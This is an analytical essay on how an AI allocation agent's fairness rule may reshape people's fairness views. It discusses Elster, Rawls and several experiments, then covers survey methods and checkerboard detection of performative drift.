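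The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book considers the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit. Whatever we do will then satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them cannot guide our choices. Case B of the formal model has the same problem, because retraining in that case can end in a perfect fit at very different shares.

Elster writes about wants, and a fairness judgement isn't quite a want, since an assistant can call 25 percent fair and still wish she had more. But she may have stopped thinking about a larger share because she had no prospect of getting one. Her judgement would then have much the same origin as the fox's judgement that the grapes were sour.

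In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster describes such preferences as lacking autonomy because the source of the change lies outside the person. He includes adaptation to what is possible, to what other people do and to what one has done before, as well as opposite reactions, such as wanting something because it is forbidden or wanting to be different from others. Staff who turn against a rule just because the company imposed it therefore haven't weighed reasons any more than staff who accept it out of habit.

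Elster admits that he can't define autonomy in positive terms. He suggests that autonomous preferences are those that irrelevant causes have not shaped, but calls this explanation "singularly unhelpful". He separates autonomy from morality because conformity can lead people to want good things. Staff may therefore agree with a good rule out of habit.

Elster is willing to accept preferences as they are for purchases that affect only the buyer. But a citizen's preference about how to divide things also affects others, who may legitimately object if that preference is defective. The same applies to a fitted fairness rule. If well-paid team leaders have got used to a 75 to 25 split, their agreement affects assistants who may never have accepted that split.

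Some philosophers think Elster's criticism is too broad. A person who gives up an impossible career and comes to love another has adapted to her options, and may have good reason to be glad of it. A Buddhist who trains himself to want less changes his desires knowingly, while the desires of Elster's fox change without his noticing. These philosophers judge such a change by whether the person would approve of it if she understood it.

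### Standing by one's own view

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers one way to describe such approval. Frankfurt distinguishes what people want from what they want to want. An unwilling addict wants a drug but would rather not act on that desire. An assistant might similarly notice that 25 percent has come to seem fair to her, and wish that it hadn't. If she is content with her new view, she endorses it in something like Frankfurt's sense. But a year under the agent may have influenced her attitude toward the view as well as the view itself, and it isn't clear why the attitude should count for more.

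In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks for more than contentment. He starts from considered judgements, which people make calmly and without standing to gain from them. A person compares these judgements with a general principle and revises one or the other until they fit, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. An assistant who tried this might find that a 25 percent share conflicts with her belief that equal work deserves equal pay. But if living with the agent has changed that belief too, she could reach an equilibrium that the agent helped to produce. She would have a better chance of noticing the agent's influence if she also considered rival principles and the arguments for them.

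Rawls expected people who grow up under just institutions to acquire a sense of justice that leads them to support those institutions, and he counted this in favour of his principles. But he also had separate arguments that the principles were just. A company that justifies its rule only by its staff's agreement has no such argument, so it matters a great deal whether the rule produced that agreement.

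One could object that every fairness norm comes from exposure. If fairness is a convention, as Binmore holds, an assistant's earlier belief in equal shares also came from the arrangements she grew up with. In that case, the company can't dismiss her new view because of its origin without dismissing the old one too.

This seems right, but not all agreement is equally informative. If the staff would have accepted 15 or 40 percent just as readily after a year, their acceptance of 25 is no reason to prefer it to the others, or to reject it. The same is true of their old answer of 50 if they would have defended any other custom as firmly. A designer should therefore find out whether people would also have come to accept a worse rule.

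### Actual inequality and legitimate inequality

Research on incomes suggests that people's standards of fairness at least partly follow the income differences that already exist. In *Income Inequality Influences Perceptions of Legitimate Income Differences* (2017), the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump reports four experiments, three of which showed that experiencing inequality personally, or learning about inequality in one's country, can change which income differences people think are legitimate. People who perceived larger differences accepted larger ones.

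In the supplement, Trump compares Democrats and Republicans in the second experiment. Both groups called more inequality fair after receiving the information, and the point estimate suggests that Republicans may have reacted about twice as strongly. The adjustment was therefore not limited to people on the right, who might be expected to mind inequality less.

Trump's fourth experiment found that the motive to justify the existing system was one cause of the effect. This motive is closer to sour grapes than to learning, because someone who has it would also find reasons to accept a different system. But a person who learns that surgeons earn far more than she thought may reasonably infer that their work is harder or their training longer, and change her judgement of their pay. The experiments that used information also don't show what years of living with inequality would do, since people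 can take in a survey figure within seconds.

Trump concludes that future studies could assume that people adapt their expectations to inequality instead of demanding more redistribution. However, a person can do both. Suppose someone believes a director earns 10 times as much as an assistant and considers 5 times fair. She then learns that the true figure is 30 times, and now considers 10 times fair. She now thinks the director is overpaid by 20 times an assistant's salary, up from 5, so she may want more redistribution than before. A designer who saw only that her standard had moved towards the actual ratio would misjudge how content she was.

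Inequality might also make people more eager to justify the system. Trump and White (2018), in *Does Inequality Beget Inequality?*, treat this as a separate prediction that needs its own tests. If it were true, it could create a feedback loop in which objections weakened as inequality grew. The evidence that people adjust their standards doesn't establish such a loop.

### A principle chosen behind a veil

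People can also choose a principle in conditions that favour impartial reasoning and then face pressure to abandon it. In Rawls's veil of ignorance thought experiment, people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues based five online studies on this idea. Of the 2,508 participants, 2,101 passed the comprehension checks.

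Each participant belonged to a group of four who harvested trees from fields of different quality, and earned a bonus that grew with the harvest. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help those with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Some participants chose before they knew their own field, and a control group chose afterwards. The other three players were bots, but only participants in the fourth study learned this beforehand.

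Behind the veil, more people chose the principle of helping the worst-off. In the first study, their odds of choosing it (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) were 9.3 times as high as in the control group, with a 95 percent interval from 2.7 to 37.6. In the next three studies, the odds were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. People could still see bar charts of the outcomes, so the wording seems to have influenced their moral reasoning.

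Weidinger and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their chosen principle but would now be worse off under it. The table shows how many of these people repeated their choice in the second study, which had 890 participants.

| Original choice | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
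|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Two-thirds of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off were willing to keep this principle even when it put them at a disadvantage. A wish to appear consistent can't easily explain this, because people who had chosen the other principle had just as much reason to be consistent, yet only 29 percent of them repeated their choice. People who had mentioned fairness, equality or equitability when explaining a choice made behind the veil were also more likely to stand by it.

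The comparison with the control group is harder to interpret. A player who knows that she has a poor field may choose to help the worst-off because this helps her. When she gets a better field, she no longer has that reason to keep the principle. Nobody behind the veil could choose on that basis. The gap between 66 and 30 percent may therefore come partly from who made the original choice, not only from a stronger commitment to it.

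Weidinger and colleagues call repeating a choice against one's interest "reflective endorsement". Repeating the choice does suggest that a person supports a principle for reasons beyond what she gains from it. But the second choice was hypothetical, and the second study took only about 11 minutes on average. Participants also chose without learning that the veil might have influenced them, so they didn't have to defend their view knowing how it arose.

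### Exposure to a rival rule

A designer can test whether people would have accepted another rule just as readily by having some of them live under one. In a hypothetical example, a company randomly assigns staff to rule A, rule B or neither. A year later, it describes both rules to everyone and asks which they consider fairer. Fifty percent of those who lived under neither rule choose rule A, compared with 70 percent of those who lived under A and 55 percent of those who lived under B.

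Suppose that experience of either rule adds c points to A's support, and that each rule also pulls people e points towards itself. If these effects simply add up, then

50 + c + e = 70

50 + c − e = 55

Adding the equations gives c = 12.5, and subtracting them gives e = 7.5. Exposure moved people 7.5 points towards whichever rule they had, on top of a 12.5-point shift towards A in both groups.

The 7.5 points look like habituation because their direction depends on which rule people had. The 12.5 points common to both groups are more encouraging for A, since even people who lived under B ended up slightly more favourable to A than people who had neither rule. Staff under both rules may have learned something relevant, such as that some assistants do much more work than others, which rule A may take into account while B doesn't.

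But the shift common to both groups need not come from learning. Both rules might give team leaders more than half, with A giving them more than B does. If a year under either rule gets people used to favouring leaders, both groups will move towards A out of habit. Staff under B may also have heard the company praise A. The assumption that the two rules pull equally could also be wrong, as the table shows.

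| Explanation | Lived under neither | Lived under A | Lived under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift and equal pulls | 50 | 50 + 12.5 + 7.5 = 70 | 50 + 12.5 − 7.5 = 55 |
| Habituation to A and backlash against B | 50 | 50 + 20 = 70 | 50 + 5 = 55 |

Under the second explanation, people got used to A and were annoyed by B without learning anything. The three percentages fit both explanations equally well. Even the 7.5 points are ambiguous, because people get to know their own rule best and may have discovered real advantages in it.

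Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 200 independent answers in each group, the 95 percent interval for the common part would run from about 4 to 21 points, and it would be wider if colleagues influenced one another's views.

The company could learn more by giving some unexposed staff the information that the others got from experience, such as typical awards and complaints under both rules. If their support for A rose from 50 to about 62 percent, learning would be a good explanation for the common part. If it stayed at 50, the company should suspect habit or backlash, although some things may be hard to learn from a report.

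### Telling people how their view arose

Once the company has these results, it could tell a random half of the staff who lived under A that 70 percent of everyone who did so prefer it, compared with 50 percent of people who never had it and 55 percent of those who had B. The other half would read something equally long about the bonus scheme. If support for A fell much further among those told the results, this would suggest that many people didn't endorse their view once they knew where it came from.

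People may also drop the view because they dislike the idea that the company influenced them. This may be what Elster calls anti-conformity, which is no more autonomous than the habit it replaces. They may have had good reasons for preferring A and forgotten them in their annoyance. To check for this, the company could ask again after a few weeks, when the annoyance may have passed.

Unchanged support is not conclusive either, because adaptive preferences form without the person noticing. An assistant could sincerely reply that exposure may have influenced her colleagues but not her, and for many people this would be true. If exposure only ever moved people towards A, 50 of the 70 percent would have preferred it anyway, and the figures can't identify who they are. So the company can tell people that exposure influenced their group, but it would be wrong to tell any individual that her view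 came from it.

### Changing roles

Researchers could ask an assistant who calls the rule fair to imagine being the team leader, or to do the leader's job for a while. If she changes her mind as soon as the rule works against her, her earlier answer probably reflected self-interest. Weidinger and colleagues used this method, which is well suited to detecting self-interest.

Having people switch roles is much less useful for detecting habituation, because someone who has seen the same split every month may find it normal in either role. Herz and Taubinsky's results also suggest that a habit can survive a change of role. Their estimates draw partly on people who had swapped roles, and the offers people had seen still influenced what they would accept.

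Considered agreement can also fail the test. A person may still judge the old principle fair but choose the one that gives her more, just as people who believe in fair taxes may look for loopholes. The designer should ask separately which division she now considers fair and which she would choose. If only her choice has changed, she may have given in to temptation.

### Reasons that carry over to new cases

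An assistant might say that leaders deserve 75 percent because they lose their jobs if a project fails. The company can then describe a project in which the assistant bears that risk and the leader doesn't. If she gives the larger share to the assistant, her judgment seems to depend at least partly on who bears the risk. If she still gives leaders 75 percent and looks for another reason, she may be defending what she is used to.

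But people differ in how well they can explain themselves. An articulate person may find a principle after the fact that covers every new case, and someone with a sound sense of fairness may be unable to say what it rests on. People can also get their reasons from the company's publicity. Someone who has memorized its arguments may apply them correctly to new cases without ever having considered an objection.

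Asking people for reasons may also change the view the designer wants to examine. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster discusses the theory, which he associates with Jürgen Habermas, that politics should transform people's preferences through public debate. According to the theory, people in such a debate find it hard to argue for a proposal just because it benefits them, so they have to appeal to the common good, and in time they come to hold the preferences they began by faking.

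Elster is largely sympathetic to the theory but sees a danger in explaining this change by dissonance reduction, people's tendency to bring what they think into line with what they say. That process doesn't generally produce autonomous preferences, and the theory requires people to change their views because the arguments are good. A company that holds a meeting about its bonus rule would have trouble telling which had happened, since people could leave with the same new opinion either way.

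Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their first choice before offering them the second. Those who wrote about fairness may have kept to their principle because they believed in it, or because it was awkward to abandon an argument they had just written. Asking a random half of the participants for their reasons only after the second choice would have helped separate these explanations.

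Elster also warns that demanding forms of participation favour privileged people, who are more likely to take part in discussion. If only staff who can spare an afternoon give their reasons, the company may mistake its team leaders' considered view for everyone's.

### Persistence after withdrawal

If a designer switches the agent off and people keep their new view, this doesn't show that they endorse it on reflection. A considered view should last because the reasons for it remain, but habits often outlast their causes too. In Case B of the formal model, people keep their latest view when a rule stops acting on them, even though the model doesn't include reasons.

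The persistence of a view supports endorsement over habituation only to the extent that endorsed views are more likely than habits to last. Suppose the designer thinks the two explanations are equally probable. If 80 percent of endorsed views and 80 percent of habits last six months, learning that a view has lasted that long leaves the probabilities at 50–50. Even if only 60 percent of habits last six months, the probability of endorsement rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent.

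Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions when people's fairness choices persist. Treiman and colleagues found that people kept rejecting low offers after their answers had stopped training an AI, and concluded that they had formed a habit. When people kept a principle after they were no longer behind the veil of ignorance, Weidinger and colleagues took this as a sign of reflection. Weidinger's participants had a financial reason to change, which makes that interpretation more plausible, but Treiman's participants also gave up small amounts of money by refusing offers.

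If people instead return to their old view after the company withdraws the rule, this doesn't prove that the new view was a habit. They may infer that the company found something wrong with the rule, or they may have reconsidered and changed their minds for good reasons.

Removing the reason for the rule as well as the rule would be more informative. If leaders got 75 percent because they risked losing their jobs, and the company then made those jobs secure, people who had accepted that reason should no longer consider 75 percent fair. Those who still do may have another reason, and the company should ask whether they do before concluding that they are just used to the number.

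## Measuring whether fairness views have moved

A designer has to establish that people's fairness views have changed before asking whether they accept a rule out of habit or on reflection. An allocation agent produces a lot of data while it runs, and its owner may be tempted to rely on that data to show a change.

### The agent's own records

A drop in complaints does not by itself show that people have come to consider a rule fair. Suppose an agent gives assistants 25 percent of each bonus, and the company receives 40 complaints in the first month and 5 in the twelfth. The assistants may now think the rule is fair, but they may also have noticed that complaining never got anyone a larger share, or the angriest may have left. Acceptance rates are no more reliable, because assistants who can refuse an offer will decide based on what they would get instead, and more of them will accept when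 other jobs are scarce.

The error between the rule and newly collected judgements also shrinks when people's judgements follow the rule, as in Case B of the formal model, so this comparison is less rigorous than it seems. A similar problem arises when people check a language model's work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and COVID-19, with five people on each excerpt. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked unaided, while the same labels scored 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Some of the difference may be real improvement, if the suggestions drew attention to labels people had overlooked, but we can't tell how much from the higher score.

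### A baseline from before launch

The company therefore needs answers from before anyone has lived under the rule, and it should question the same people at least twice, because answers vary even when nothing has happened. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues is a good model. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' left-right positions so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. In two of the six, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, while in two others the features split evenly. The company could mix obvious and difficult cases in the same way. If answers to the obvious ones start to vary, people have probably stopped paying attention.

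Two rounds before launch also show how large a later shift must be to stand out from noise. Suppose 200 assistants each name a fair percentage in both rounds, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average change then has a standard error of 10/√200, or about 0.7 points. If the average moves by more than about 1.4 points after launch, this kind of noise is unlikely to explain it, though the company would still have to find out whether the rule caused the shift.

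Answering the same questions repeatedly may also change people's answers. In the kidney study, participants whose answers were fairly stable relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, although no rule was in use. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether these people were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. In each round, the company should therefore also question some staff who have never taken the survey. If they have been under the rule for as long as the regular panel but answer differently, the repeated questioning may be the reason.

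### Choices and judgements

No single instrument measures everything that a rule could change.

| Instrument | What it measures | What else can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest acceptable offer in an ultimatum game | Willingness to give up money rather than accept a low share | Expected offers, need for money |
| Dividing money between two strangers | Fairness judgement, expressed in a choice | Copying a familiar split |
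| Naming a fair division in a fixed case | Fairness judgement | Strategic answers |
| Predicting the division in the same case | Fairness expectation | News about the agent |
| Krupka–Weber ratings | Belief about what others consider appropriate | Any obvious answer to agree on |

In the ultimatum game, each participant should enter her smallest acceptable share before seeing an offer, with real money at stake.

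When she divides money between two strangers, her own income isn't at stake, so her choice is closer to a fairness judgement. The company can make this choice costly too, by starting from the agent's 75 to 25 split and charging her a dollar to change it. If she pays to make the split equal, that is stronger evidence that she objects to 75 to 25 than if she only says so.

For direct judgements, the company should write its cases once and never reword them. One might read: "A leader and an assistant worked full-time on a project and earned a bonus of 1,000 dollars. How much should the assistant get?" A separate question should ask how much the assistant would actually get at this company. Cases about money the agent doesn't divide, such as tips, would also help show whether a new view extends beyond bonuses.

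### The Krupka–Weber method

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, pay people to reveal what they think others consider appropriate. Participants read about a situation and rate each action the person in it could take as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The experimenter then picks one action at random and pays 5 or 10 dollars to everyone whose rating matches the most common one in the session. Participants who want the money therefore have to guess how others will rate the action, whatever their own view. The scale has no neutral option because people might choose it just to match one another.

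The four possible ratings are scored, from lowest to highest, as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. One group of 107 people rated a dictator game in which a player with 10 dollars could give any amount to a player with nothing. For giving 2 dollars, 35 percent chose the lowest rating, 51 percent the second lowest, 10 percent the third and 4 percent the highest, an average of −0.44. Giving 5 dollars averaged 0.87. Another 92 people rated a version in which both players started with 5 dollars. Taking 3 dollars from the other player averaged −0.67, even though it leads to the same 8 to 2 division as giving 2 dollars in the first version.

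The company therefore has to describe the agent's decisions the same way in every survey. If it writes that the agent "awards" assistants 25 percent in one survey and "takes" half of their equal share in the next, the ratings could fall even if the norm hasn't changed.

Suppose the average rating of a 25 percent share rises from −0.5 before launch to 0.4 a year later. Staff now believe that their colleagues find 25 percent acceptable, which is a fairness expectation, but they may not find it acceptable themselves. The ratings also don't show that 25 percent has become a fairness norm. To establish that, the company would need to ask staff how they think colleagues split money when software doesn't dictate the split, and then observe how staff split it under those conditions.

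The method has held up well in tests. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, got similar ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in their review *Experimental methods*, report that paying participants usually makes little difference to the results, although most of these tests used dictator games, where norms seem to be clear. They expect the method to do worse when several norms compete or norms are changing, and both may be true at a company that has just introduced an agent. For instance, if 25 and 50 percent both get high ratings, there may be one norm that allows either, or two rival norms.

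A well-known rule could also give participants an easy way to match each other's ratings. They might all rate 25 percent highest because the agent uses it, without believing that anyone approves of it. Charness and colleagues cite studies that tested for this kind of distortion where a well-known law applied or participants knew what others were doing, and found none, which is somewhat reassuring.

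### The same rating for a different division

Before an automated agent starts dividing bonuses, an assistant gets 40 percent of a bonus and rates her share 7 out of 10 for fairness. A year later, the agent gives her 25 percent, and she rates that 7 too. She may have changed her mind about 25 percent, or she may be using the scale more generously.

Health researchers use the term response shift when the meaning of people's ratings of themselves changes. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the definition that Sprangers and Schwartz proposed in 1999, which covers three kinds of change:

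- Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standards. In an example from *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, someone rates her chronic pain 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and afterwards rates the same chronic pain 5.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much the different parts of the thing matter to her.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what she takes the thing to be.

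When measuring views on fairness, only recalibration is clearly a measurement problem. If an assistant now gives more weight to who bears the risk, or now thinks fairness means treating all teams alike, her view has changed, and the company should want to know about it.

Anchoring vignettes are one way to detect recalibration. King, Murray and colleagues developed them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004) to compare survey answers between countries. Respondents rate themselves and several hypothetical people described in short passages. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so King and colleagues attribute differences in ratings of the hypothetical people to how respondents use the scale. The simplest correction replaces a respondent's self-rating with its position among her ratings of the hypothetical people.

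This works less neatly for fairness. How far the person in a vignette can walk doesn't depend on who is reading, but readers may really disagree about whether her bonus is fair. If the assistant rates a 25 percent share higher than she did a year ago, that may be the very change the company is looking for. It therefore also needs vignettes that the agent is unlikely to have affected, such as the snow-shovel question from the survey by Kahneman and colleagues. Her ratings might look like this:

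| Case | Before | After, if her view of 25 percent changed | After, if she uses the scale more generously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own share (40 percent before, 25 after) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Another assistant gets 40 percent | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Another assistant gets 25 percent | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| A shop raises shovel prices after a storm | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If her view has changed, only her rating of the vignette about 25 percent goes up. If she is using the scale more generously, her ratings of all three vignettes go up by 3 points. But the same increase would appear if she had become more tolerant of unfairness in general, so the company should also ask her to name a fair percentage. If she said 50 before launch and still says 50, a more generous use of the scale is the better explanation.

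Another approach is to ask people afterwards to rate how things were before. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces this "then-test" to a 1979 study of training meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the training, although interviews suggested it had helped them, so the researchers suspected that the participants' standards had changed. The then-test is easy to run, but it relies on memory, and an assistant who has got used to 25 percent may forget how much she once objected to it.

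Designers should also be cautious about attributing a change to response shift. *Response shifting* reviewed 14 studies that used qualitative methods. In all 14, the researchers inferred that response shift had occurred, but in ten they mentioned possible alternative explanations.

### People who leave and people who answer strategically

Keeping a panel together is hard. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed all the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The sessions ran for only about two weeks and paid $12 an hour. A company panel would have to last for years, and staff who dislike the rule have the most reason to leave.

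Suppose 60 of 100 assistants call 50 percent fair, and the other 40 call 25 percent fair. The average is 40 percent. Half of the first group then leaves and nobody changes their mind. Among the remaining 70, the average is (30 × 50 + 40 × 25) / 70, or 35.7 percent, so views seem to have moved 4.3 points towards the agent's rule.

The company can correct this by comparing the 70 with their own earlier answers, which also averaged 35.7. But it doesn't know what the 30 who left would say now. If they all still called 50 percent fair, the average for the original 100 would be 40, and if they all now said 25, it would be 32.5. The company should report this range or try to reach some of the people who left.

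Staff may also tailor their answers to how they think the company will use them, as people did when they believed they were training an AI. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of behavior in an experiment in which 750 participants used a music player. People who learned that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who learned that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of the participants also reported adjusting their behavior in this way on real platforms. If assistants hear that one survey question will set their share, their answers to it are likely to be the least reliable.

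The company should therefore keep its measurement survey separate from the data it uses to refit the rule, tell staff this, and keep its word. Paying people to match others' answers, as Krupka and Weber do, may also help. Charness and colleagues cite a study in which payment reduced bias when participants had a selfish reason to answer inaccurately. But if assistants all expect each other to exaggerate, they will have to exaggerate too to win the prize.

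### When the average stays the same

A company might survey 50 team leaders and 50 assistants. Before launch, both groups say on average that assistants should get 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each group. A year later, the leaders' average is 30 and the assistants' is 50, with the same standard deviation within each group. The overall average is still 40, so a company that tracks only this figure would see no change. The overall standard deviation has risen from 5 to √(25 + 100), or 11.2, which shows that people disagree more. The company has to compare the groups' averages to see who disagrees with whom.

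Such a split could also affect how people behave. In experiments on cooperation, Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2025) varied what participants learned about other people's behaviour. Participants' behaviour varied more when others' behaviour did, and most participants preferred extreme actions to intermediate ones when others were polarised. If staff respond to disagreement about bonuses in the same way, a split could persist or deepen.

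A smaller spread in ratings doesn't always mean that people agree more. Charness and colleagues point out that ratings must bunch together when their average is near either end of the scale. On the Krupka–Weber scale, the variance can't exceed 1 − m², where m is the average rating, so the standard deviation can reach 1 when the average is 0 but only 0.44 when it is 0.9. Reporting how many people chose each rating is therefore safer.

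The Krupka–Weber method can also hide a split between groups. Charness and colleagues report that participants with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, didn't draw on their own group's norms in the matching task unless the experimenters drew attention to their identity. The company should therefore pay assistants for matching other assistants' answers and leaders for matching other leaders' answers, and tell them so. It should also choose its subgroups before launch. If it tests 20 groups afterwards at the usual 5 percent level, it can expect about one to show a "significant" shift by chance.

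## Finding out whether the deployed rule caused the change

Suppose a regional authority uses an allocation agent to divide each town's housing-repair fund between homeowners and tenants, giving tenants 50 percent. Before the launch, residents said on average that tenants should get 40 percent. A year later they say 45 percent. Careful surveys can establish that this rise is real, but rents may have gone up in the same year, or a newspaper may have run a series on damp flats, and either could explain the rise.

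Drift is a change over time in the views that designers fitted a rule to. Performative drift is the part that the deployed rule causes, and intrinsic drift is the rest. The authority needs to know how much of the 5 points is performative drift.

### Why ordinary drift detectors can't answer this

Software teams often use drift detectors to learn when a model is out of date. As *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, these methods generally measure how similar recent data are to earlier data and compare the result with a preset threshold. A detector might raise an alarm at the rise from 40 to 45, but the alarm would be the same whether the agent or the rents had caused the rise.

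Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give a medical example of the difficulty. Severely ill patients are more likely to get a certain treatment and less likely to recover. If a hospital starts admitting more of them, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes, although the treatment works as well as before. Without a record of how ill the patients were, nobody can tell from the data whether the treatment's effect has changed.

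Both kinds of drift can also occur at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − m_t)·D(θ) + m_t·P_t

D(θ) is the part that responds to the deployed model, P_t is the part that changes for outside reasons, and m_t is P_t's share. Many such mixtures have an average of 45. The agent could have moved everyone to 45, or it could have moved half the residents to 43 while rising rents moved the other half to 47.

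The mixture also affects retraining. In Case A of the formal model with a = −1.2, people react so strongly against the rule that retraining produces growing swings. Lee and Zrnic's result implies that if 30 percent of the answers came from people whom the rule doesn't affect, each swing would be only 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as large as the last, and the rule would settle. So an authority can't conclude from smooth retraining that its rule has little effect on people.

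### A checkerboard of predictions

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues propose a method for isolating performative drift called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a pattern that reverses at fixed intervals.

Suppose software predicts whether loan applicants will repay, using each applicant's income on a scale from −1 to 1. For the first 1,000 applicants, the checkerboard predicts that everyone above zero will repay and everyone below zero won't. For the next 1,000 it predicts the opposite, and it keeps alternating. If predictions influence who applies later, perhaps because successful applicants tell similar people, the mix of applicants should shift one way in one trial and the other way in the next. A recession could also change the mix, but its effect is unlikely to reverse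 every 1,000 applicants.

The method then compares the first 100 cases in each trial with the last 100. For each predicted outcome, it calculates how much the shares of correct and incorrect predictions changed. If 25 of 50 "will repay" predictions are right at the start of a trial and 30 of 50 at the end, the share of correct predictions has risen by 10 percentage points.

Finally, a Mann–Whitney test ranks all these changes by size and checks whether the changes for correct predictions tend to rank differently from those for incorrect ones. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a detection.

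The team knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift, so they simulated it. Each time a prediction for a type of case hit a chosen target, that type became more common or, in some tests, less common. They ran each setting 50 times with 100,000 cases per run. In the tests where cases became less common, the method detected the two strongest effects in 94 and 100 percent of runs and a weaker one in half of them. It detected the weakest in only 4 percent of runs, below its 10 percent false alarm rate when there was no effect.

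The team also added simulated drift to real datasets. The method detected drift almost perfectly in data on drinking water and loan applications for all but the weakest effect. It detected none in data on credit card fraud, because only 0.172 percent of the cases were fraudulent.

Across all the experiments, the false detection rate was between 0 and 20 percent. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but a test with a threshold of 0.01 should give a false alarm only about once in 100 tests. An alarm is therefore useful evidence of performative drift, but it doesn't prove it. Suppose someone thinks drift is 50 percent likely, and the method detects it half the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is absent. An alarm then raises the probability of drift to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent.

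Intrinsic drift caused few false alarms in these tests, but sudden changes that came more often than the trials switched made real effects harder to detect. The method can also give wrong results when a group of cases drifts across the pattern's boundary mid-trial.

The team compared the checkerboard with two ordinary drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN detected drift well when the deployed model caused it, but it can't distinguish this performative drift from intrinsic drift. DDM signals drift when errors rise, and it never detected the performative drift because the feedback loops had made the model's predictions more accurate. DDM would also miss the drift caused by a self-reinforcing fairness rule, because the rule's fit improves as people come to accept it.

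### When fewer cases follow the pattern

An organisation would probably want its usual model to decide most cases and the checkerboard to decide the rest. The team tried this with a model that also caused drift. When the checkerboard decided every case, it detected the drift in all runs. Detection fell to 58 percent when the model decided a quarter of the cases, and to 4 percent when it decided half. A finer pattern, which contradicted the model on some of its cases in every trial, detected the drift in all runs when the model decided a quarter of the cases, but in only 12 percent when it decided half.

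Detection fell because the model quickly pushed the simulated population into a stable state, leaving no further drift to find. When the model decided at random, and so caused no drift, the checkerboard could leave as many as 75 percent of the cases to it before detection dropped much. The housing authority should therefore start looking for performative drift before the launch. By the second year, views may have stopped shifting because the rule has already changed them.

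### Later work

Retraining can make performative drift harder to recognise. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025), simulated credit data moved steadily in one direction while the model stayed the same. When the researchers retrained the model after every round, the drift changed direction and results varied much more from run to run. The authority should therefore keep its rule unchanged while it measures the rule's effect.

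Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, run the test before deployment. They randomly assign one of two predictions to each case and compare the outcomes. Random assignment matters because a model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ anyway.

They also estimate how many cases each group needs. If the outcome occurs with probability p in one group and q in the other, then with S = p + q, D = p − q and a significance level of 5 percent, the number is

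N = 3.84 × (2S − S²) / (2D²)

Suppose the authority shows randomly chosen residents a series of decisions made by one of two rules. Afterwards, 50 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other call an equal split fair. S is 1.05 and D is 0.05 in size, so the formula gives about 766 people per group. But with that many people, the expected result only just reaches significance, so a test would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, the authority would need roughly twice as many.

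Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. With 500 residents per group, a difference of 5 points would lie in such a region, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The test can also miss effects that cancel out in the average, such as tenants asking for more while homeowners offer less.

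In most of their tests, Gower-Winter and Krempl simulated the effect or added it artificially to real datasets. The only exception was data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. An item's position had a statistically significant effect on clicks among men (p = 0.014) but not among women (p = 0.87). Even among men, the effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52 percent of the time. These data also concern clicks made within seconds. Even having people read about a rule for a few minutes can't show how living under it for a year affects them.

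### Alternating between two defensible rules

A checkerboard requires some deliberately wrong predictions. In fair allocation, this would mean giving people shares that nobody could justify to them, only to see how views changed. A tenant with a leaking roof has a claim on the repair fund, and studying public opinion is not a good enough reason to ignore it.

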